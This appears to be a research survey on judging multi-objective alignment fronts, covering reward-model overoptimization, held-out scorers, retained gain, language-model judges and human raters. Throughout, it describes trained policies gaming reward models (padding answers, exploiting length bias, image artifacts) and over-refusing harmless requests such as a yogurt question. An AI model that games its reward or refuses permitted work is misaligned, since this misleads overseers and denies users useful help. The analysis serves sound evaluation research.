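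When Lee and colleagues replaced the summary scorer with the DeBERTa model, MAESTRO produced nearly identical summaries at every weight, and its front collapsed to a single point. They attribute this to the DeBERTa and faithfulness scorers being almost independent. But both summary scorers had a rank correlation of −0.19 with faithfulness, and the original one did produce a spread of points, so independence can't be the whole explanation. A difference in the scale of the scores might be part of it.

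The DeBERTa model is also an odd choice for scoring summaries because it tends to give longer text higher scores on other tasks, although nobody seems to have measured this tendency on summaries.

### How the errors combine

The helpfulness and humour scorers may have opposite length biases. Suppose that 50 extra words add 0.5 to the helpfulness score and subtract 0.5 from the humour score, whatever the words say. At equal weights the two effects cancel, so changing the length doesn't change the policy's reward. The policy can raise its reward by adding 50 words at the helpfulness endpoint or cutting 50 at the humour endpoint, which moves those points by (0.5, −0.5) and (−0.5, 0.5) in (helpfulness, humour) scores. The front gets wider even though the answers are no more useful or funny.

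If both scorers favoured length, longer answers would instead push the whole front outward.

The helpfulness and harmlessness models probably err in opposite directions on refusals too. Refusals are short, so a helpfulness model that favours length would score them too low, while the harmlessness model scores them too high. The yogurt question involves no real conflict, because a normal answer is both helpful and harmless. Chehbouni and colleagues surveyed 100 influential papers that cite the Anthropic dataset, and half described the trade-off as a consequence of safety itself rather than of crude objectives or poor data. Some of the conflict is real, as with a request for instructions on killing someone, but these errors would make it look larger.

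Harmlessness was also the exception in an older experiment. In *On Diversified Preferences of Large Language Model Alignment*, Zeng, Dai and colleagues (2023) trained a reward model on each of five preference datasets and used all five models to score the harmlessness comparisons. The harmlessness model's scores shifted in one direction, while the scores from the helpfulness, web-based answer, assistant chat and summary models shifted in another. Those four models may all be biased toward fuller answers, or they may all reward doing what the user asks, which is reasonable for an assistant.

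### Characteristic failures in image generation

Research on image generation gives the clearest evidence that each reward model fails in its own way. In *Pareto-Guided Optimal Transport for Multi-Reward Alignment*, Ba, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained the image generator Stable Diffusion 3.5-Turbo against four reward models and recorded what went wrong with each.

| Reward model | Accuracy at predicting human preferences | What the images look like after too much optimization |
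|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 60.3% | Blurred and pixelated, with lost detail |
| HPS | 72.9% | Oversaturated, with distorted sharpness and vertical stripes |
| ICT | 87.6% | Overly smooth, with little depth (the mildest case) |
| HP | 88.5% | Artifacts along edges and oversaturated colour transitions |

Training on all four together first produced the distortions typical of HPS, at step 200. After HPS was removed and training restarted from an earlier checkpoint, the blurring typical of CLIP appeared at step 600. After CLIP was also removed, training on ICT and HP stayed stable up to step 800. The two less accurate models, HPS and CLIP, failed first, although HPS failed before CLIP despite being the more accurate of the two.

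Needless refusals and very short jokes could be the equivalent signs in text, but the comparison is loose because the training methods differ. Ba and colleagues passed gradients from the reward models directly into the image generator, so training could find tiny image changes that raised the score. PPO gives a language model only the score of each response, which makes such precise exploits harder to find.

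## How much of a front's gain survives other reward models?

A false gain should shrink when a reward model with different mistakes does the scoring. Retained gain measures how much of the improvement is left:

retained gain = improvement under the independent scorer / improvement under the training scorer

Each improvement is the trained policy's average score minus the reference policy's, divided by the standard deviation of the reference policy's scores so that reward models with different ranges share a common scale. For example, if training raises a helpfulness score by 4 points and the reference policy's scores have a standard deviation of 2, the improvement is 2 standard deviations. If the same policy gains 0.6 points on a held-out helpfulness model, where the reference policy's scores have a standard deviation of 0.5, the improvement there is 1.2 standard deviations. The retained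 gain is 1.2 / 2 = 0.6.

The ratio is only useful for an objective that training improved. At the harmlessness endpoint, helpfulness often drops according to both scorers, and dividing one drop by the other would be confusing.

### What to expect from a held-out score

In the Gaussian model, the retained gain at an endpoint equals the correlation between the two scorers on the reference policy's responses. Training on a reward r moves the mean of another score h by Cov(h, r)/β and the mean of r by Var(r)/β. Dividing each shift by the standard deviation of its score and taking the ratio gives Cov(h, r) / (SD(h) · SD(r)), which is the correlation. β cancels, so the retained gain doesn't depend on how far the policy has moved.

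With true quality and each model's error at variance 1, a policy trained on one reward model has these retained gains:

| Independent scorer | Calculation | Retained gain |
|---|---|---|
| True quality | 1 / √2 | 0.71 |
| Held-out model, independent errors | 1 / 2 | 0.50 |
| Held-out model, error covariance of 0.8 with the training model | 1.8 / 2 | 0.90 |

A held-out reward model whose errors are independent of the original model's understates how much of the gain survives, because its noise widens the spread of its scores without adding to the improvement. If its errors are similar to the original model's, most of the false gain shows up again, so it overstates how much survives. The two effects cancel when the models' errors have a covariance of about 0.41, but evaluators would not know whether a given model met that condition.

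If the errors are independent, dividing the result by the held-out model's correlation with true quality corrects it. In the table, 0.50 / 0.71 recovers 0.71.

The retained gain can be low even between closely related scorers. Yang and colleagues report a correlation of 0.60 between two versions of a DeBERTa reward model, which implies that a policy trained on one version would keep only about 60% of its gain on the other. A retained gain well below the correlation on the reference policy's responses, or one that kept falling during training, would be more worrying because it would suggest that the scorers disagree more about optimized responses than about ordinary ones.

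The retained gain can also vary along a front, and a single figure for the whole front would not show this. In the earlier case where two reward models share errors and the true qualities conflict, the true retained gain is 0.71 at the endpoints but 0.31 at the midpoint.

### The MAESTRO test

Lee and colleagues ran the most direct test of published fronts. They rescored the responses that each method had already produced for the harmlessness–helpfulness fronts on BeaverTails and the Anthropic data, using one held-out reward model per objective. Since the responses stayed the same, any change in the fronts comes from the scorers. The held-out harmlessness model comes from a 2023 project called Aira.

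The MAESTRO paper compares its method with MORLHF, Rewarded Soups, Bone Soups, Rewards-in-Context and Panacea. It omits MO-ODPO because that method's fronts collapsed in the paper's reimplementation, which used small adapters on a 7-billion-parameter Llama model. The paper attributes the collapse to this setup rather than to MO-ODPO itself.

MAESTRO's front was still the outermost on both datasets under the held-out models, while the Rewards-in-Context front fell well inside those of the reinforcement learning methods. Lee and colleagues show these results only as a plot and give no held-out hypervolumes, so the retained gain can't be calculated. The table shows the hypervolumes they report for BeaverTails under the training rewards, averaged over five random seeds. They give none for MORLHF. The last column shows the hypothetical result if every method kept half its gain on both axes.

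| Method | Hypervolume, training rewards | Standard deviation over seeds | Hypervolume if half the gain survived |
|---|---|---|---|
| MAESTRO | 10.59 | 0.22 | 2.65 |
| Bone Soups | 9.48 | 0.11 | 2.37 |
| Rewarded Soups | 8.79 | 0.08 | 2.20 |
| Panacea | 7.72 | 0.32 | 1.93 |
| Rewards-in-Context | 6.60 | 0.22 | 1.65 |

Halving both axes, along with the distance to the reference point, cuts each area to a quarter and leaves the order of the methods unchanged. The order would also stay the same if only a tenth of each gain survived. MAESTRO's continued lead is therefore good evidence that the lead isn't just an artifact of the two GPT-2-large reward models, but it gives little evidence of how much of any method's gain is real. Lee and colleagues conclude that their training improves the actual trade-off rather than fitting the policy to its scorers. The plot supports this for the comparison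 between methods, but all of them, including MAESTRO, could have exploited the training rewards to a similar degree.

Where the Anthropic fronts bend back at the harmlessness end, each further step toward harmlessness has a negative retained gain, even if the policy is still better overall than the reference policy.

Lee and colleagues also didn't rescore the humour and helpfulness fronts, where MAESTRO leads Bone Soups by 27% under the training rewards, compared with 12% on harmlessness and helpfulness. Its hypervolume on humour and helpfulness is 8.87, and Bone Soups' is 6.98. On summaries, MAESTRO scores 1.48 and Bone Soups 1.47, so there is hardly a lead to test.

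Some evidence about humour comes from a different experiment, in which Lee and colleagues took a policy trained only on harmlessness and helpfulness and prompted it for humour and helpfulness instead. It covered most of the front reached by a policy trained on humour and helpfulness, and its range was four to five times as wide as the base model's with the same prompts. The policy had never trained on the humour classifier, so it can't have learned to exploit it directly. But the prompt asks for brief, casual replies, which may score highly on the classifier whether or not they are funny.

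Lee and colleagues tested their own method, chose the held-out models and ran the baselines themselves. For example, they ran Bone Soups without its extrapolation step because the released code tunes that step on validation data that overlap with the training data. The reason is sensible, but the step might have helped Bone Soups. They did give Rewarded Soups and Bone Soups the same PPO settings as MAESTRO, and they published a plot in which their own front gets worse on the Anthropic data. Still, an independent replication with reported numbers would be much more useful than another plot.

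### Why did Rewards-in-Context do badly?

Lee and colleagues argue that training on target scores ties Rewards-in-Context unusually closely to the reward models that supplied them. The policy learns which responses those models score highly, so there is less reason to expect it to do well on others.

This is plausible, but reinforcement learning also pushes a policy toward whatever the same reward models score highly, and the Gaussian model predicts no difference between the two approaches. With all means at zero, responses that score t on the training reward have an average held-out score of t · Cov(h, r)/Var(r). When both scores are measured in standard deviations, the fraction of the gain retained is the correlation between the scorers, as it was for a policy trained by reinforcement learning.

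Any real difference must come from something the Gaussian model leaves out, and extreme targets are a good candidate. Rewards-in-Context often requests the maximum score on an objective. Few training responses score close to the maximum, and much of their score may come from errors. A model that learns to imitate them could reproduce the errors along with the quality. If this is the cause, requesting more moderate scores should narrow the gap on the held-out models without any retraining.

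It is also possible that Rewards-in-Context learned less. Lee and colleagues write that it trains well under the given reward models, but it had the lowest hypervolume of the five methods on BeaverTails before any rescoring. Its front was already some distance inside MAESTRO's, and without held-out numbers it is hard to tell how much further it fell after rescoring. They didn't test their explanation separately, so I treat it as a reasonable guess.

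### Fronts from policies that never saw a reward model

Another way to get a held-out score is to train without a reward model and use one only for evaluation. Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) did this in *Reward-free Alignment for Conflicting Objectives* with RACO, which computes a DPO loss for each objective from comparisons and looks for an update that improves both. When the gradients of the two losses conflict, RACO corrects their weighted average, but limits the correction so that an objective with a small weight can't dominate the update.

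The RACO experiments used four Qwen and Gemma models with about 4 billion parameters each, trained on BeaverTails comparisons. Two 7-billion-parameter models from the BeaverTails team, the unified reward and cost models, scored the responses. RACO generally achieved a better trade-off than AMoPO and DPO loss weighting, which also learn directly from comparisons. With most of the weight on harmlessness, RACO scored slightly lower than the other two methods on harmlessness but much higher on helpfulness.

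The small loss of harmlessness may not mean much in practice. In one example from Chen and colleagues, two versions of a RACO model received a request for a sexually explicit scene. The version with 80% of the weight on harmlessness refused in one sentence. The version with equal weights also refused, but offered to write a romantic scene instead. Chen and colleagues think the offer might still risk harmful content, while many people would see it as the better response.

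None of the three methods maximized the unified models' scores, so these fronts compare the methods more fairly than most. But the unified models are probably not fully independent, since they come from the same team as the comparisons and may have learned from many of the same labels. These fronts also don't have a retained gain in the usual sense, because there is no training reward to put in the denominator. Chen and colleagues plotted weights from 0.2 to 0.8, which leaves out the endpoints, where policies usually move furthest from the reference policy.

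Another front, for summary quality and conciseness, is based on how strongly the policy favours the preferred summary over the rejected one in 2,000 held-out pairs, not on scores for generated summaries. RACO had the best front on this measure too. But a policy can rank two existing summaries correctly and still write poor ones, because the DPO loss leaves most other responses unconstrained. Counting the words in new summaries would have tested conciseness directly.

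### Synthetic fronts

Synthetic experiments avoid having to choose a held-out scorer, because the experimenter defines the ground truth. In Zhou and colleagues' 2023 experiment with gold models, MODPO did at least as well as MORLHF at the KL coefficients they tried.

The true front is unknown even though the gold models supply true scores, because nobody can search every possible language model for the policies that are optimal under the gold rewards. The experiment can therefore rank methods, but it can't measure how far the best one falls short of that front.

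Agnihotri, Jain and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Objective Preference Optimization*, used a problem small enough to know the true front. Both the prompt x and the response y are numbers between 0 and 1. Two formulas give the true rewards, and the Bradley–Terry model turns them into comparisons. In their first example, the rewards are

r₁ = e^x + √y − y and r₂ = −sin x − y²

The policy can't change x, so only y matters. As y increases from 0, the first reward rises until y = 0.25 and then falls, while the second falls throughout. Every response between 0 and 0.25 is therefore Pareto optimal, and any response above 0.25 scores lower on both rewards than y = 0.25.

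The study that introduced MOPO also trained DPO policies on comparisons for one reward, on pairs where both rewards gave the same label, or on labels from a weighted sum of the rewards. The DPO policies all missed large parts of the true front, while MOPO came close to it. MOPO maximizes how often people would prefer its responses on a primary objective, while keeping the other objectives above chosen thresholds. Because estimates from limited data can be too optimistic, it applies each threshold to a deliberately low estimate. Agnihotri's doctoral dissertation, *Multi-Objective Reward and Preference Optimization* (December 2025), includes the same experiments and compares the learned policies with both the reference policy and the true front.

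Their second example uses the rewards (x + y)² and log((1 + x)/(1 + y)), so a larger y always raises the first and lowers the second. If the policy must give one response to each prompt, every fixed choice of y is Pareto optimal, but the resulting front curves inward. At x = 0, choosing y = 0.7 gives rewards of about (0.49, −0.53), while choosing y = 0 or y = 1 with equal probability gives average rewards of about (0.50, −0.35), which is better on both. Since language models can randomize in this way, the relevant true front for them is the straight line between the two ends, and a method that closely follows the inward curve falls short of it.

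These toy problems are a good test of whether an algorithm can find a front from comparisons, and a method that fails them has a problem. But passing them is weak evidence that the method resists overoptimizing a learned reward model. The training pairs are spread evenly over every possible prompt and response, so the policy can't move to a region that the data failed to cover. Real text has a practically unlimited number of such regions.

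### What makes a second scorer competent?

A held-out model needs to be accurate as well as independent. One that produced random numbers would have independent errors, but it would show a retained gain near zero however good the policy was. The model also needs to be accurate on the test prompts and on the responses that optimized policies produce. For example, the GPT-2-large harmlessness model and its held-out replacement may give similar scores to refusals of BeaverTails questions but unrelated scores to answers about the health benefits of yogurt.

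Researchers don't agree on which reward models are good enough to serve as the standard. In *InverseRLignment*, Sun and van der Schaar (2024) evaluated policies with what they call golden reward models, which they credit partly to Yang and colleagues. The GPT-2-large harmlessness model appears to be one of these, but Rewards-in-Context, HaM and MAESTRO use it as a training reward. Similarly, Chen and colleagues used the GPT-2 summary model and the BART faithfulness detector to judge RACO's summaries, but MAESTRO trains on both. A model is no more accurate as a judge in one paper than as a training reward in another.

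Sun and van der Schaar fine-tuned GPT-2 to imitate GPT-4's responses to the Anthropic harmlessness prompts, and the fine-tuned GPT-2, a far weaker model, received a higher harmlessness score than GPT-4 itself. They note that GPT-4's content filter blocked some of the test prompts, which may explain part of the result, and that good responses to these prompts take only a few forms. If the golden reward model overrates refusals, a small model that has learned to decline politely could easily outscore GPT-4 without being safer in any useful sense.

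They also used best-of-n to compare a reward model trained on the Anthropic comparisons with one trained to distinguish the fine-tuned policy's responses from the original policy's. The second reward model matched or beat the first on the golden scores. This result is more convincing than the previous one because the golden model probably gives the first an advantage. If the golden harmlessness model was also trained on the Anthropic comparisons, it should share some of the first model's errors.

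Adding a third scorer can help to show how accurate the other two are. If all three have independent errors, the training reward's correlation with true quality is

√( corr(training, A) · corr(training, B) / corr(A, B) )

where A and B are the two held-out models. When all three correlations are 0.5, this gives 0.71, the correct answer in the earlier example. But if the training model's errors have a covariance of 0.8 with those of A, the formula gives 0.95 instead. Three scorers from the same dataset could therefore make a training reward look almost perfect, so a third reward model is most useful if it learned from different people's judgements.

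## How much survives language model judges and human raters?

Language model judges and people usually confirm that multi-objective training improved a policy, but their ratings can show a much smaller gain than the training scorer's. In one test of maths explanations, the gain was 39 percentage points according to the judge that had labelled the training data, but 23 according to the majority vote of three people. Judges can also rank the methods in a different order than the training scorer does.

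Researchers can have a language model judge score any objective by describing it in words, without collecting comparisons first. But the scores then depend partly on the wording.

### A judge separates two similar policies

*Gradient-Adaptive Policy Optimization* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reports on two policies that received similar scores from the models used in training but not from GPT-4o. Its method, GAPO, computes a separate gradient for each objective, rescales the gradients so that neither dominates, and looks for an update that improves both objectives. The rescaling depends on a setting p. With p = 1 the gradients have equal length, and with p = 2 the gradient that was longer becomes the shorter one.

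They trained a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model against the reward and cost models of Safe RLHF, an earlier method that maximizes helpfulness subject to a limit on harm. The same reward and cost models then scored its responses to test prompts from the Anthropic data and from PKU-SafeRLHF, the dataset used to train those two models.

| Policy | Helpful, PKU-SafeRLHF | Harmless, PKU-SafeRLHF | Helpful, Anthropic | Harmless, Anthropic |
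|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 2.33 | 1.78 | 5.75 | 5.25 |
| PPO on helpfulness only | 9.52 | −11.77 | 9.44 | −5.02 |
| PPO on harmlessness only | −7.21 | 13.05 | −2.53 | 13.07 |
| Safe RLHF | 5.02 | 1.83 | 7.62 | 5.70 |
| Fast RL (adjusts the weights during training) | 6.93 | 6.08 | 12.37 | 8.54 |
| MGDA (like GAPO, but without rescaling) | 7.34 | 5.94 | 10.90 | 8.22 |
| GAPO, p = 1 | 7.48 | 7.92 | 12.56 | 9.82 |
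| GAPO, p = 2 | 7.67 | 6.81 | 12.87 | 9.58 |

The harmlessness-only policy refuses most prompts, but ranking by average score over the two objectives on PKU-SafeRLHF would put it above the original model, at 2.92 compared with 2.06.

The two GAPO policies have similar averages. On PKU-SafeRLHF, p = 1 averages 7.70 and p = 2 averages 7.24. On the Anthropic prompts, they average 11.19 and 11.23, respectively. Li and colleagues then had GPT-4o compare each policy's responses with the original model's. They tested helpfulness on 129 prompts from AlpacaEval, a public set of test instructions, and harmlessness on 83 red-team prompts written to provoke unsafe answers. In these comparisons, p = 1 did much better than p = 2.

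Li and colleagues take this as evidence for the p = 1 rescaling. Overoptimization could also explain it, if the p = 2 policy got more of its score from errors in the training models. But the prompts changed along with the scorer, and the table shows that new prompts alone can reorder policies. The helpfulness-only policy has the highest helpfulness score on PKU-SafeRLHF, yet on the Anthropic prompts it trails both GAPO policies by more than 3 points under the same reward model. Also scoring the responses to the 212 judge prompts with the training models would have separated the two effects. The judge samples are also small, so a win rate near 50% has a 95% margin of error of about 9 points with 129 prompts and 11 points with 83.

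Using different prompts for the two objectives also lets a policy do well on both tests by answering ordinary questions well and refusing dangerous ones, because neither test requires trading one goal for the other. On PKU-SafeRLHF, the same responses received both scores, so refusing a dangerous request could raise one score and lower the other. Both designs are reasonable, but they would produce differently shaped fronts from the same policies.

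GPT-4o judged only individual policies. Li and colleagues also trained P-GAPO, a version that takes user weights, at helpfulness weights of 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8, but they scored the resulting front only with the models used in training. P-GAPO mostly beat MORLHF at the two middle weights and did slightly worse at the outer two, and both methods dominated Rewarded Soups. The small differences between P-GAPO and MORLHF are the least certain part of this result, because GPT-4o had reversed the order of two policies that the training models scored almost equally.

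### Fronts plotted from judge scores

A few researchers have put judge scores on the axes. *GenARM* (Xu, Sehwag and colleagues, 2024) does this for a method that uses small reward models to steer a frozen language model as it generates text. Each reward model scores every possible next token, and the user's weights determine how much each score counts.

The GenARM paper used GPT-4 to compare each setting's responses with those of the base model, Alpaca-7B, for helpfulness and harmlessness on the same 500 prompts. Each axis shows the percentage of wins plus half the percentage of ties, so a policy no different from the base model would score near (50, 50). GenARM's front lay outside Rewarded Soups' front and was comparable to the one from multi-objective reinforcement learning. In a second test, 7-billion-parameter reward models steered a 65-billion-parameter Alpaca model and again produced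 a range of trade-offs.

None of the three methods trained on GPT-4's ratings, so GenARM's lead over Rewarded Soups is more convincing than a lead on training rewards would be. But we can't calculate how much of a gain on the training rewards is retained, because the published front shows only win rates and there is no matching front on the training rewards.

Zhou and colleagues also plotted a full front from judge win rates. GPT-4 rated harmlessness, and GPT-3.5 rated helpfulness because of GPT-4's content policy. If one of these judges is better at telling good answers from bad, the front will be stretched along that judge's axis, so its slope is a poor measure of how much helpfulness a user gives up for each gain in safety. Xu and colleagues used GPT-4 for both axes, telling it that the helpfulness ratings were "only for research purposes" and that it should disregard legality and ethics.

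Gupta and colleagues, by contrast, reported judge win rates as a supplement to a front whose axes were training rewards.

Win rates also compress large gains. Suppose the quality of both models' responses follows a normal distribution with the same spread, and the responses are independent. A policy that is better by 1 standard deviation wins 76% of comparisons, one that is better by 2 wins 92%, and one that is better by 4 wins 99.8%. Doubling the gain from 2 to 4 adds only about 8 points. The ends of a front have often moved furthest, so a win-rate plot can make their progress look stalled when it isn't. Training rewards have no such ceiling, which will explain part of the difference between the two kinds of plot.

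### What did the judge have to rate?

Li and colleagues and Xu and colleagues both adapted their judge prompts from Safe RLHF, but the prompts measure different things. Li and colleagues' GAPO harmlessness prompt lists 14 kinds of harm, then adds that a response which already avoids them "has to try to bring more helpful information". Xu and colleagues told GPT-4 to ignore helpfulness when rating harmlessness and to ignore harm when rating helpfulness, so an answer to a dangerous request should score higher than a refusal on helpfulness.

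The GAPO wording can make an ordinary trade-off look like overoptimization. Suppose the judge's harmlessness rating is 80% harmlessness and 20% helpfulness, and a policy moves from 5 on both to 6 on harmlessness and 1 on helpfulness. Its harmlessness has improved, but the rating stays at 5 because 0.8 × 6 + 0.2 × 1 = 5. A reader who compared that rating with the training score would conclude that the gain had vanished.

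Something like this may have happened to the harmlessness-only policy. On PKU-SafeRLHF it gained 11.27 points of harmlessness over the original model, almost twice the 6.14 points gained by GAPO with p = 1. Yet Li and colleagues describe GAPO as competitive with the single-objective policies when GPT-4o did the scoring. The extra 5 points might be mostly error in the cost model. Alternatively, both policies may have been safe on nearly all 83 prompts, leaving no room for a difference, or the judge may have marked down bare refusals for being unhelpful.

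Scoring harmlessness strictly separately from helpfulness also has a drawback. A harmlessness judge that ignores helpfulness has no reason to penalize a needless refusal, such as refusing to discuss yogurt, so the refusal would lower only the helpfulness score. Someone who thinks of harmlessness as good judgement about risk would want it to lower the harmlessness score too.

### One overall verdict

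After scoring the safety fronts with reward models, Chen and colleagues used GPT-5.1 as a further check on RACO's safety results. They compared RACO with the two baselines, AMoPO and DPO loss weighting, at three helpfulness weights, and asked GPT-5.1 for a single verdict that considered both helpfulness and harmlessness but put harmlessness first.

On Qwen3-4B-Instruct, RACO won between 51% and 79% of these comparisons. On Gemma3-4B-Instruct, it won 46% to 49% at helpfulness weights of 0.2 and 0.5, and 55% and 64% against the two baselines at 0.8. The paper doesn't state the number of prompts, but the percentages fit 83 prompts with ties counted as half a win, which would match the size of the red-team set Li and colleagues used. With 83 prompts, results between about 39% and 61% are hard to distinguish from a draw, so the losses on Gemma and the wins of 51% and 55% are all weak evidence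 about which method is better.

Chen and colleagues attribute the lower win rates at harmlessness-heavy weights to the judge, which puts harmlessness before helpfulness. At those weights, RACO gives up a little harmlessness for a lot of helpfulness. This explanation is plausible, but it also makes the wins at helpfulness-heavy weights harder to interpret. At a helpfulness weight of 0.8, the user has asked for a policy that mostly favours helpfulness, but the judge still puts harmlessness first, so a policy that ignored the weights and always gave the safest response could win.

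In an example from that setting by Chen and colleagues, a user tells a model trained from Gemma's base version that they will break the brakes on an annoying person's bike. The AMoPO policy's reply calls this a great plan and suggests making the brakes less effective, while RACO's reply advises against it and suggests talking to the person. Nearly everyone would prefer RACO's answer, whatever their weights. On less extreme prompts, the preferred answer should depend on the weights, and a fixed overall verdict can't test whether a policy follows them. An evaluator could fix this by asking about each objective separately, then combining the two ratings using the weights given to the policy.

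### Length, order and the comparison model

Language model judges, like many reward models, tend to favor long answers. The helpfulness prompts of Li and colleagues and of Xu and colleagues tell the judge to avoid length bias, but they also ask for completeness and depth of explanation, which take more words. A policy that learned to pad its answers for a reward model could therefore keep some of its false gain when a judge scores them.

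Xu and colleagues encountered the length problem in a separate experiment on general instruction following, which compared GenARM with best-of-16 on the 805 prompts of AlpacaEval 2. This benchmark reports a raw win rate and a win rate corrected for differences in length. Against answers from Tulu2-7B, a relatively small model, GenARM did better on both. Against GPT-4's answers, GenARM had the higher raw win rate, but best-of-16 had the higher length-corrected rate. Each method's responses were the same in every comparison. Xu and colleagues explain that the best-of-16 answers were much shorter than GPT-4's, so the correction helped them. In direct comparisons, GenARM won on both measures.

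This matters for fronts because a judge-based front usually compares every point with one fixed model. Responses at some points may be much longer than that model's, and responses at others much shorter, especially if one objective favours long answers and the other favours refusals. Changing the comparison model or adding a length correction could then move the two ends of the front in opposite directions. Publishing the average response length at each point would let readers see when this is likely.

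Judges may also favour whichever answer comes first. Li and colleagues and Xu and colleagues both instruct the judge not to let position affect its scores, but this may not work. Presenting every pair in both orders and averaging the results is more reliable.

### People and two judges on the same gain

In *Simultaneous Multi-objective Alignment Across Verifiable and Non-verifiable Rewards*, Shen, Xia and colleagues (2026) used both a second judge and human raters to check an improvement. They trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model to solve maths problems correctly and explain the solutions engagingly. Their method, MAH-DPO, gives the model a separate output head for each objective and trains each head with DPO on comparisons for that objective. At inference, it mixes the heads' predictions according to the user's weights.

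Accuracy is checked against an answer key, so it needs no judge. For engagement, a larger Qwen model both labelled the training data and scored the results, so it is close to a training scorer. To see whether the engagement gain depended on using this model as the judge, Shen and colleagues asked GPT-4o to rate solutions to 500 problems and had three people label solutions to 100 randomly chosen problems as engaging or not.

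The last column of the table below gives the retained gain relative to the Qwen judge on the same number of problems. For yes-or-no ratings, the base model's scores have a standard deviation of √(p(1 − p)), where p is the share of its solutions rated engaging.

| Scorer | Problems | Base model | Trained policy | Gain in points | Retained gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen judge | 500 | 50.1% | 87.3% | 37.3 | – |
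| GPT-4o | 500 | 84.2% | 96.8% | 12.6 | 0.46 |
| Qwen judge | 100 | 46% | 85% | 39 | – |
| Person 1 | 100 | 39% | 68% | 29 | 0.76 |
| Person 2 | 100 | 62% | 91% | 29 | 0.76 |
| Person 3 | 100 | 80% | 94% | 14 | 0.45 |
| Majority of the three | 100 | 64% | 87% | 23 | 0.61 |

Every scorer's ratings showed an improvement. Treating the two sets of majority ratings as independent gives a 95% range of roughly 12 to 34 points for the gain, so it is unlikely to be due to chance.

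The share of solutions judged engaging rose according to both GPT-4o and the original judge, Qwen, but GPT-4o's gain was only a third as large in percentage points. Shen and colleagues write that the two sets of results closely match in both direction and scale. GPT-4o's gain was smaller partly because it already called 84% of the base model's solutions engaging, which left less than 16 points to gain. The judges seem much closer on the share of solutions that were not engaging, which fell by 80% according to GPT-4o and by 75% according to Qwen.

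Correcting for this ceiling raises the retained gain. The correction assumes that quality is normally distributed and that each scorer applies its own pass mark, so the gain can be measured as a shift of the distribution instead of a change in the pass rate. The retained gain is then about 0.75 for GPT-4o and 0.68 for the majority of human raters. Between a half and three quarters of the gain therefore survived, depending on the scale used.

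The Qwen judge's pass rate differed from the human raters' by 18 points on the base model's solutions but only 2 points on the trained policy's. If the judge had been stricter than people by the same amount on the probit scale for both policies, it would have passed about 75% of the trained policy's solutions instead of 85%. It was more lenient toward the policy trained on its own labels, which is what overoptimization would produce. With 100 problems, a difference of this size is only suggestive.

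GPT-4o and the Qwen judge come from different developers, but GPT-4o's ratings are also less independent because both models received the same instructions. Both were told to look for "intuitive explanations and relatable examples", and Shen and colleagues used nearly the same words in their prompt for generating engaging solutions. Without any training, that prompt raised the Qwen judge's engagement rating of the base model from 51% to 70%. A policy that adds an everyday example to every solution might satisfy both judges, whether or not the examples help anyone follow the maths. Human raters can catch this kind of error if they judge by their own sense of what is engaging.

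The human raters' majority verdict matched the Qwen judge's on 77% of the solutions. Because both called most solutions engaging, they would have agreed on about 58% by chance. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement and equals 1 when agreement is perfect, was 0.45. This is enough agreement to detect a gain of 20 or 30 points, but too little to rank nearly equal policies reliably.

The points on the MAH-DPO front are nearly equal. Over five weight settings, the Qwen judge's scores ranged only from 86.4% to 88.4% for engagement and from 71.9% to 73.5% for accuracy. One endpoint or the other dominated each of the three middle settings. The human raters saw only the base model and the equal-weight policy, so their ratings support the large jump between those two but don't test the shape of the front. Shen and colleagues also trained policies for helpfulness, honesty and truthfulness,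 goals that conflict on about a quarter of samples. They scored those policies with reward models and did not include them in the human check.

Having people rate a whole front would take far more work. In the human check, three people rated two policies on 100 problems, which took 600 ratings. Rating eleven policies on two objectives the same way would take 6,600, and 100 problems per policy would still be too few to separate neighbouring policies on the front. Detecting a 2-point difference in engagement near 87% would take about 2,200 problems per policy if the ratings were independent. The same people would also have to rate every policy, since the most and least generous of the three raters differed by 41 points on the base model.

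## How can overoptimization be told apart from other causes, and tested for?

The clearest sign of overoptimization is a training score that keeps rising while independent scores level off or fall. Most published fronts show only finished policies, so readers can't see whether this happened. Other problems can also make a front look better than it should, and each has its own control. One method may have optimized harder or had more tuning, the researchers may have plotted their luckiest results, or the summary number may favour one shape of front.

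### Unequal optimization

A policy that has moved further from the reference policy often has a higher training score, even if its method is no better. For this reason, *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023), which introduced DPO, compares methods on both reward and KL divergence. Its sentiment experiment used 22 training runs with different strengths of constraint, such as KL targets of 3, 6, 9 and 12 for PPO, and measured each policy every 100 steps. DPO earned more reward than PPO at the same KL divergence, even when PPO trained on the true reward function. The experiment measured reward with that same function, so DPO's lead came from better optimization rather than from exploiting a proxy.

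The same control works for a Pareto front. For every weight vector, an evaluator can compare the methods' scores at the same KL divergence from the reference model, such as 5, 10 and 20. If one method's lead disappears, it probably led only because it had moved further from the reference model.

Taking these readings from checkpoints of a single run uses less compute than training separate runs with different KL coefficients, but it can mislead because a run can pass the same KL divergence twice, possibly with different rewards. *Dense Reward for Free in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2024) plots reward against KL divergence during training, and the curve for ordinary training ends in a hook because the KL divergence overshot and then came back down. Separate runs avoid this ambiguity.

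The KL axis also has to measure the same quantity for every method. *Unifying Stable Optimization and Reference Regularization in RLHF* (2026) introduces a method called DAR, which penalizes distance from a mixture of the initial policy and the current one. The paper plots this mixed distance for DAR. It is probably smaller than the distance from the initial policy alone, which would make DAR appear to reach a given reward with less divergence from the initial policy than it does. Response length also affects KL divergence, which adds up over tokens, so a ten-token refusal has less room to accumulate it than a 128-token answer.

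An evaluator comparing methods as different as PPO and best-of-n could match them on training reward. Matching them on KL divergence is the wrong control because PPO moves much further from the initial model, according to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025). If two methods both gain 2 standard deviations on the training reward, but one gains 1.2 on a held-out reward model and the other gains 0.6, the second probably owes more of its score to errors in the training reward model.

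Tuning one method more than another can also create a lead. Suppose a method's score varies across settings with a standard deviation of 1 point. The best of 3 randomly chosen settings will score about 0.85 points above the average, and the best of 18 about 1.8 points above. *KL-Regularised Q-Learning* (2025) compared a new algorithm, KLQ, with standard PPO. The two had nearly the same reward at each KL divergence, and the differences looked like noise. But the default settings came from earlier tuning for PPO, so the comparison may understate how well KLQ can perform.

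Lee and colleagues tried three learning rates for Panacea. For MO-ODPO they also varied two other settings, which makes 18 combinations if they tried them all. To check that the learning rate shared by MAESTRO and Bone Soups didn't favour MAESTRO, they trained both at three rates. Changing the rate shifted both fronts and altered their length, but MAESTRO had the better front at every rate.

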